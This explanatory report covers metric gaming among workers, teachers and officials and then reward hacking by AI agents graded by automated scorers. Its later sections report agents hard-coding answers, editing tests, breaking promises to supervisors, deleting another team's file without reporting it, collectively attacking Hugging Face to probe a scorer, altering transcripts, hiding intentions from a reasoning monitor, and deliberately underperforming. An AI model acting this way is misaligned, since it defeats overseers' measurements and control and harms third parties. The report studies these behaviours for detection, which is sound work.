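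Under the European Union's directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and only a human can decide to suspend or close an account. In the preamble, the EU adds that a worker who disputes such a decision should get a reasoned reply within two weeks. The freelancers in Rahman's study got no explanation and had no way to appeal.

The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls these the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency. The EU's general data protection law already required "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, but the directive is more specific about what platforms must explain. The directive does not cover ordinary warehouses and offices.

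*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws by 1 December. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Most workers in the other 23 countries will have to wait, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law puts it into effect.

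The required disclosure falls between the two conditions of the Kenyan experiment. A driver might learn that the acceptance rate matters more than the star rating, but not how many refusals it takes to lose a trip. The Kenyan participants saw the exact value of every call. Drivers can work out some of the missing numbers by comparing results over months. Platforms will also find it harder to respond by quietly changing the rule, because they must give advance notice of changes that affect working conditions.

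## How can an overseer tell gaming from real improvement?

If a warehouse's average scan rate rises from 80 items an hour to 90, the pickers may have learned where the goods are, or they may have learned to scan copied barcodes. The warehouse can't tell which from the rate alone, so it needs other evidence. It can compare the rate with a measure that isn't rewarded, search the detailed records for patterns that honest work rarely produces, change how it collects the data and see whether the rate jumps, or open a random sample of parcels. The best studies of these tests come from schools and local government, where teachers and officials also have reasons to want good numbers.

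### A measure that earns nobody a reward

Workers who have really improved should also do better on a second measure of the same thing, even if that measure has no consequences for them. If only the rewarded score rises, gaming is a likely explanation.

American states test nearly all pupils in certain grades every year and use the results to judge schools. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, normally every two years, and little depends on the results. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the average state gain did not appear on NAEP. Earlier studies, including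 Brian Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), found a gap about twice as large.

A gain that doesn't appear on the second measure can still be real. State tests follow each state's curriculum, so pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't test. NAEP's small samples also make it imprecise. The typical error in one state's two-year change is 0.044 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap between the tests. Comparing the tests can reveal a gap across many states and years, but it can't show that one state inflated its scores in a particular period.

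Comparing score levels on high-stakes and low-stakes tests can miss inflated gains. A Manhattan Institute report found that the two levels closely track each other and concluded that the high-stakes results are reliable. But levels depend heavily on pupils' backgrounds, as the report acknowledges, so schools with well-off pupils would score high on both tests even if some of them had inflated their recent gains. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that artificial gains also turn up on low-stakes tests. If so, an overseer has to protect the comparison measure from tampering too, even though it carries no reward.

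### Patterns that honest scores rarely show

When a reward depends on a cut-off, gaming can leave too few scores just below it and too many just above. New York's high school students needed 55 or 65 points out of 100 on the state's Regents exams to graduate, and until 2012 teachers at their own schools marked the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. They estimated how many students should have scored near the cut-offs by fitting a smooth curve to the number of students at each of the other scores. They concluded that teachers had lifted about 6% of all exams over a cut-off, and 44% of those within easy reach of one. On the history exam, according to Andrews (2016), a student was 14 times as likely to get 65 points as 64.

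The students could not have produced this spike by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the chart that converts raw points into the final score. Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored 60 to 64, but correcting honest mistakes doesn't explain the spike either, because it would lower some scores as well as raise others and wouldn't stop exactly at the pass mark.

Bunching is harder to interpret in workplace data. A picker with a target of 100 items an hour may speed up at 95 and slow down at 100, so many shifts end just above the target even though every scan is genuine. Looking for bunching also misses inflation unrelated to the cut-off. If New York's teachers had given every student three extra points, the whole curve would have shifted and stayed smooth.

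Gaming can also leave traces in individual answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for Chicago teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' multiple-choice tests. Someone in a hurry may fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets, leaving an improbable block of identical answers in the class. Pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Their scores should jump that year and then gain little or even fall the next, because they haven't learned anything extra.

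Either sign can occur by chance. The two signs were only weakly related in most classes, but the share of classes with a jump and a relapse rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the thresholds they set.

They then altered real answer sheets to see what the method would miss. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught a little under 60%, but only 34% if the corrections were scattered across the test. It wrongly flagged 2% of simulated classes in which an excellent teacher had achieved gains of that size honestly.

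*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes how researchers checked their suspicions of cheating in Chicago schools. A few weeks after the spring tests, school district staff retested about 120 classes with a different version of the exam. The classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, but only 12.6 when measured by the retest. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, or 21.1 when measured by the retest. The district opened 29 investigations based on the retests, so nobody faced discipline because of an odd answer pattern alone.

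### A change in how the data are collected

If reports change abruptly on the day someone new takes over the reporting, but the thing they describe stays the same, the old reports were probably wrong. The size of the jump shows how far off they were.

Chinese city officials' chances of promotion depended partly on low pollution figures. Local bureaus collected the readings and passed them to the central government, which did not validate them. A new system then sent readings from monitoring stations to the central government automatically and in real time. Cities switched on different dates, with deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms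 per cubic metre. The average after the switch was 99.5, so the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution.

The stations still measured PM10 with the same instruments, and satellite readings showed no jump in haze, so it is very unlikely that the air itself got worse on the day of the switch. The researchers also estimated the jump in reported PM10 separately for 74 cities, and in 33 of them it was too large to attribute to chance. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). A city with no clear jump may have reported honestly, or its readings may have varied too much for a small jump to show.

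The jump includes the effect of anything else that changed on the same day. The new rules, for example, required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily figure, up from 12. This stopped officials from leaving out the dirtiest hours, but it may also have removed some gaps that weren't deliberate.

Employers could use the same design by introducing new scanners at different warehouses on different dates. If the scan rate drops on the first day at each site, some of the earlier scans may have been false, or the new scanners may be slower to use. To tell which, the employer would need a separate measure like the satellite's, such as the weight of goods leaving the building.

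The test reveals only the gaming that the new method prevents. Even with automatic stations, officials in China can alter the air around the monitors. Caixin Global's *What bad air?* (2018) reports that the city of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water near two monitoring stations during smog. Other measures do reduce pollution, but are concentrated near the monitors. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes research that found official documents from 72 cities mentioning measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust control. After automation, satellites were 10.1% less likely to detect industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor, compared with unmonitored areas. People who live near the monitors benefit, but the readings make the rest of the city look cleaner than it is.

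In 2016 the central government went further and transferred data collection from city governments to outside operators. *Strategic capture* (2025) studies that change and notes that researchers know little about whether officials can compromise such independent monitors.

### A random audit of the goal

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured how much money had gone missing from more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken subtracted the resulting cost from what the villages had reported spending.

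Olken also tested whether the threat of a government audit would reduce the losses. Normally, a project had a 4% chance of an audit, but in about half the villages the government raised this to 100% and told the people in charge. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. Even if the engineers misjudged how much material a road needs, an error that affected all villages equally would not explain the difference between the two groups.

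Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The audit agency had a reputation for corruption itself, so some officials may have expected to get away with it. Chicago had a similar problem before 2002. The district retested about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which it disciplined anyone for cheating on the test.

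Audits also depend on how the overseer defines the goal. An engineer can estimate how much sand and gravel a road contains without learning whether the village needed a road there.

### How many audits are enough?

The number of inspections needed depends on whether the overseer wants to deter gaming or measure it. In an invented example, a warehouse's packers have to compare each order with its list before they press a button marked "checked". The software counts the presses. A packer who skips the comparison saves time and earns an extra 10 cents of bonus per order. Packers get 1% of orders wrong when they check them and 6% when they don't. An inspector opens a random share of the parcels, and a packer pays a penalty for each wrong one the inspector finds.

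Skipping the check pays as long as

gain > audit rate × added risk of an error × penalty

The added risk is 6% − 1% = 5%. With a penalty of $20, skipping stops paying once the inspector opens more than 10% of parcels, since 0.10 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.10. With a penalty of $100, the threshold is 2%. If the penalty is less than $2, skipping pays even if the inspector opens every parcel.

A high penalty saves the employer money on inspections, but it exposes honest packers to more risk. A packer who carefully checks all 1,000 orders in a week still gets about ten wrong. If the inspector opens 10% of parcels and the penalty is $20, the packer loses about $20 a week. If the inspector opens 2% and the penalty is $100, the average loss is the same, but it comes as a $100 penalty about every five weeks. The employer could raise basic pay by $20 a week to compensate, but that wouldn't remove the uncertainty.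 The formula also treats everyone as a rational cheater, whereas the call-centre experiment found that many people don't cheat even when checks are rare.

Suppose the warehouse wants to know how often packers press "checked" without checking the order. It ships 20,000 orders a week, and the software records all of them as checked. The inspector opens 400 at random and finds 16 wrong, or 4%. That is three-fifths of the way from 1%, the error rate when packers do the check, to 6%, the rate when they skip it, so they probably skipped it on about 60% of orders.

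With only 400 parcels, this estimate is rough. The number of audits needed for a margin of error m, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the share of wrong orders. For 400 audits and an error rate of 4%, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points either way, which means that packers could have skipped anywhere from 22% to 98% of the checks. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 1,475 audits, and reducing it to half a point takes about 5,900. These numbers barely change with the size of the warehouse, as long as the inspector opens only a small share of its parcels.

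Judging individual packers takes much longer. If 20 packers share the 400 audits equally, each gets 20 a week. Estimating one packer's error rate to within two percentage points takes about 370 audits, or more than 18 weeks. An employer can therefore learn from random audits that a metric has stopped working long before learning who is gaming it.

An employer can catch more people per audit by inspecting suspicious cases, but those cases don't represent everyone else. Chicago's budget covered at most 120 retests, while the researchers expected about 200 classes to cheat each year. They still reserved some retests for randomly chosen classes, because they needed to know how much an ordinary class's score would change on a second test.

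### Which designs reduce gaming?

Detecting gaming is expensive, so an employer may prefer to make it less attractive or harder to do. The evidence is stronger for some of the main options than for others, and each has drawbacks for the workers being monitored.

| Design | Evidence that it helps | Cost to the people monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Review by outsiders | Strong field evidence | The reviewer may not know about special circumstances |
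| Lower stakes | Field evidence, with mixed results | Good work earns a smaller reward |
| Team bonuses | One field experiment, which did not compare them with individual bonuses | Colleagues' mistakes can reduce their pay |
| Outcome measures | Mostly argument | They bear the risk of bad luck |
| Several metrics | Field evidence on accuracy, mostly models on gaming | Software records more of what they do |
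| Changing metrics | A comparison of classrooms | They have to learn new rules |
| A way to contest errors | Mostly argument, with indirect field evidence | Appeals take time and may annoy a manager |

The best evidence for outside review comes from New York. Score manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that scored just below the pass mark. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. In Chicago, too, cheating was about 50% more likely in classes whose teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

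Ending the practice of lifting scores over the cut-off hurt some students and helped others. Dee and colleagues estimate that lifting a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it also lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because some students moved on without a firm grasp of the basics.

Whether lower stakes would help depends on why people game the score. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a year if they failed. In classes one standard deviation below the average, Jacob and Levitt link the probation policy to a 0.43 percentage point rise in cheating and the repeat-year policy to a rise of about 0.65 points. Both increases are large compared with the overall rate of 1.1% by the same measure. Stronger classes, which had little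 to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

In New York, though, Dee and colleagues think many teachers raised scores to spare students the consequences of failing. Pressure on schools does not seem to have been the reason. Teachers lifted 60% of the scores within reach of a cut-off before the state and city began to hold schools accountable for results, compared with 42% afterwards. Reducing the pressure on teachers would do little to change their wish to protect students, but making the consequences of failing less severe might.

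In a randomised experiment on team bonuses, also in New York, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member if the whole school met its targets, which partly depended on exam pass rates. Teachers in these schools lifted 41% of scores within reach of a cut-off, compared with 44% in the control schools. The bonus evidently did not increase gaming, but the control schools had no bonus, so the experiment can't show whether team bonuses cause less gaming than individual ones.

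The main argument for outcome measures, such as the share of orders that arrive complete, is that a metric closer to the goal leaves less for workers to neglect. But a packer can lose points because a courier dropped the parcel.

Using several metrics can make an estimate more accurate. When reardon and colleagues combined state results with NAEP, the typical error in a state's estimated NAEP trend was 0.026 standard deviations, compared with 0.044 for NAEP alone. This works partly because no one is rewarded for NAEP results. Adding more rewarded metrics may help less, because people who game one often game the others. In Chicago, a class that seemed to have cheated on three tests was about 60 percentage points more likely to be flagged on a fourth than a class with no sign of cheating on those three. An employer can instead give less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, as the robust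 rule in Kenya did.

Changing a metric helps only if the change makes the trick workers are using harder. Chicago's teachers cheated about as much when the district introduced a new version of the test as when it reused an old one, presumably because most of those who cheated altered answer sheets and didn't need to know the questions in advance. But classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating. The two grades took different tests at the same time, so a teacher could not copy one set of answers onto every sheet. These classes may also have differed from others in other ways, since the district didn't combine grades at random.

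The case for letting workers contest their scores rests mainly on fairness and common sense, because a picker can see that a conveyor belt stopped when the software may not record it. Some indirect evidence on how to do this comes from Indonesia, where J-PAL reports that comment forms for villagers reduced corruption only when schools handed them out, bypassing local officials. A worker's complaint about a wrong score may likewise achieve little if it goes to the manager who entered the data.

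Complaints also correct errors selectively. *Monitoring Corruption* reports that increasing villagers' participation in monitoring reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers had a personal reason to notice unpaid wages. Workers likewise have good reason to report a scan the system missed, but little reason to report one it counted twice. If an employer corrects only the errors that workers report, the average score will drift upwards even if every complaint is justified. Random audits can find the errors that inflate workers' scores.

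## What carries over to AI agents graded by automated scorers?

Developers train and test AI agents by giving them tasks and using an automated scorer to grade the results. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score in ways its designers did not intend. It can make an agent's score as misleading as copied barcodes make a picker's. However, agents find their tricks differently than workers do, and an overseer can run tests on agents that would be impossible to run on employees.

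### How training strengthens a shortcut

Suppose a developer asks an AI to write a program that recognises leap years, and tests the program on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct program applies the calendar rule. A program that answers yes only for 2000 and 2024 also passes all four tests, but it gets 2028 wrong, so the developer can see a perfect test score without having a working program.

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully because models can otherwise learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

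A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast a model can learn a shortcut. Suppose each round of training scales an approach's share of attempts in proportion to its average score. Honest programs pass 30% of the time, stored answers always pass, and the model starts by using stored answers in 1% of its attempts. It uses them in 55% of attempts after four rounds and in more than 99% after eight. If honest programs passed 90% of the time, stored answers would take 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Models therefore learn shortcuts fastest on tasks that are very hard or that have a fault making them impossible to solve honestly.

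*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: extra tests that the agent hadn't seen, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The language model worked very well in clear cases, while the extra tests added little. One possible reason is that code can fail an extra test because of either a hard-coded answer or an honest mistake.

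### From reward models to agents

Early researchers studied this problem in models that only wrote text. Developers trained a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trained a language model to score well with it. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far, using a larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. The score used in training kept rising, but the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

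*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes such a result from 2023 as a functional relationship between true reward and KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the formula is

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws don't specify how soon a metric fails, but this formula does, at least for one method.

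Agents can now run programs and open files, so some can affect the grading itself. They can also reason about the scorer during a task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about the scorer change what a model does. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on invented documents in which it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

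The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to what the grader rewards grew during training. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the gap came mainly from the documents about rewarding honesty, which lowered the rate. These were unfinished models, and released ones may respond less.

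### How often agents cheat

In recent tests, some AI models cheated far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the two highest rates as 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

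Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

The gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates is too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar rates is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Averaging over scenarios also hides where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8%, but a company whose work resembles that one scenario could see a rate closer to 20%.

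*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times the rates they achieved without cheating.

Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the higher figure may reflect more cheating, a more thorough search, or both. Higher counts of key jamming in British police forces could likewise reflect more jamming, a more thorough search, or both.

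*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked attempted to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute used a language model to search the records and treats its counts as minimums. Asking the models was unreliable because they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

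Rates also depend on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks. No comparable rate exists outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, of which a language model labelled 217, or 6%, as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and people don't report the runs that went well, so the 6% doesn't measure how often agents reward hack.

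*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of shortcuts taken more reliable, but an agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

### One model with three scores

Cheating can make it impossible to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

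| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied.

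### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on many agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test.

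The agents soon had answers that would have passed, but they didn't rely on them. They had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Like the freelancers in Rahman's study, the agents were responding to a rule they had imagined, and much of their joint work went into getting around it.

The incident also affected the records an investigator would use to find cheating. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The alterations all appear to have been small trials. An auditor who reads only the transcript has the same problem as a manager who reads only the scan log, because whoever is under investigation may have altered the record.

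METR's account of the motive comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may leave out what really drove them. The investigators had six days on site and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### How agents differ from workers

A driver learns from a few hundred trips and may forget or misremember them. Training can give a model far more attempts, and every copy of the model then has what it learned. An agent can also work out a shortcut during a single task from the instructions or the test files, much as a picker can by watching the scanner.

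Workers spread their discoveries through forums. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether agents do something similar. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone in the first experiment, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

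Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or may simply find code that passes in the record. Both probably contribute, because agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, yet many copied rejected ones too. Not every model followed its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

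AI agents can also lose a discovered cheat quickly, whereas a warehouse worker remembers a trick the next day. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

Experimenting is risky for a worker, since a new driver can lose access to the app after a few bad ratings. An AI agent's failed run uses some of the developer's computing time but has no lasting consequence for the agent unless the developer trains on it. Few drivers would give up their account to improve a forum's advice, but in the ExploitGym incident, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help others.

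The workers' motives carry over least well. Pickers hid breaks because they needed rest, and the callers who invented more pledges when checks became rarer tended to see their employer as unfair. Agents don't get tired, and none of these tests shows that they resent a scorer. The closest equivalent to an unfair target is a faulty task. Vaid found that a note saying the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Developers can remove some of the incentive to cheat by fixing the task, just as a warehouse can by allowing time for toilet breaks.

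An overseer can also rerun the same case with a different scorer. Almog and colleagues had to compare two groups of people, because a person who has written 20 captions for ChatGPT can't then write them for a human as if for the first time. With a model, a developer can start two copies from the same point and change only what each copy believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They changed the model's beliefs through additional training, because a model that is told about the grader in its instructions may recognise a test and behave accordingly.

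### Which findings on workers apply

**Displacement.** Kouremetis told models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for solutions. A stricter version of the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the cheating that remained shifted from internet searches towards probing the test's own systems. Like the electronic logs in trucks, the instructions reduced the behaviour they targeted, but some agents looked for other ways to cheat. Cheating increased in four models, which may be partly chance. The 1,518 runs included only one attempt per model, task and set of instructions, so one extra case changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

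Vaid also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once developers rewarded models in training for passing this check, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to, so the monitor was no longer a useful measure.

**Secrecy.** Hiding the scoring rule protects a score about as weakly from agents as from workers. The ExploitGym agents' wrong guess kept them from relying on answers that would have passed, just as wrong guesses protected the hidden rules in the Kenyan experiment, but it also led hundreds of agents to investigate the scorer. Disclosure is also risky. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents in teams that saw neither this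 sentence nor any earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a different reason, to keep them out of training data. This prevents models from memorising the answers but can't stop an agent from finding a shortcut during the test.

Like Roy's machine operators, an agent may keep its score down on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that gaming can make a score too low as well as too high.

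Other findings depend on circumstances that agents don't share. Restaurant servers who stole less sold more drinks because they wanted to replace the lost income, and an agent has no income to replace. Blocking an agent's shortcut may therefore reduce cheating without improving its honest work. Job applicants who stressed how logical they were when an AI assessed them were relying on popular ideas about computers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would respond to the same grader. The size of an effect among truckers or call-centre workers doesn't predict its size among agents.

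### Is the likeness only an analogy?

A sceptic can object that "gaming" describes people with interests of their own, and that a program which stores answers is only doing what its training made likely. Several sources support part of this objection. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. METR believes the wording of instructions can influence how often models cheat, so a high rate may partly reflect an ambiguous task. If the objection is right, it would be a mistake to predict what agents will do from what resentful or tired employees do.

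The damage to measurement, however, doesn't depend on motives. The formula for validity contains only scores and quality, so it applies equally to models and pickers. Suppose four models can solve 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of tasks without cheating, and cheating adds an average of 15 percentage points to their pass rates, close to the gap that Kouremetis found.

| Model | Honestly solved | Pass rate if cheating adds 15 points to each | Pass rate if cheating adds 40, 10, 5 and 5 points |
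|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| D | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Validity | | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Equal gains from cheating leave the ranking unchanged. With unequal gains, the pass rates contain almost no information about which model is better, and the weakest model, A, ranks first. A developer who selected the top-ranked model for further training would therefore choose A, and training it with the same scorer would strengthen the cheating that put it first.
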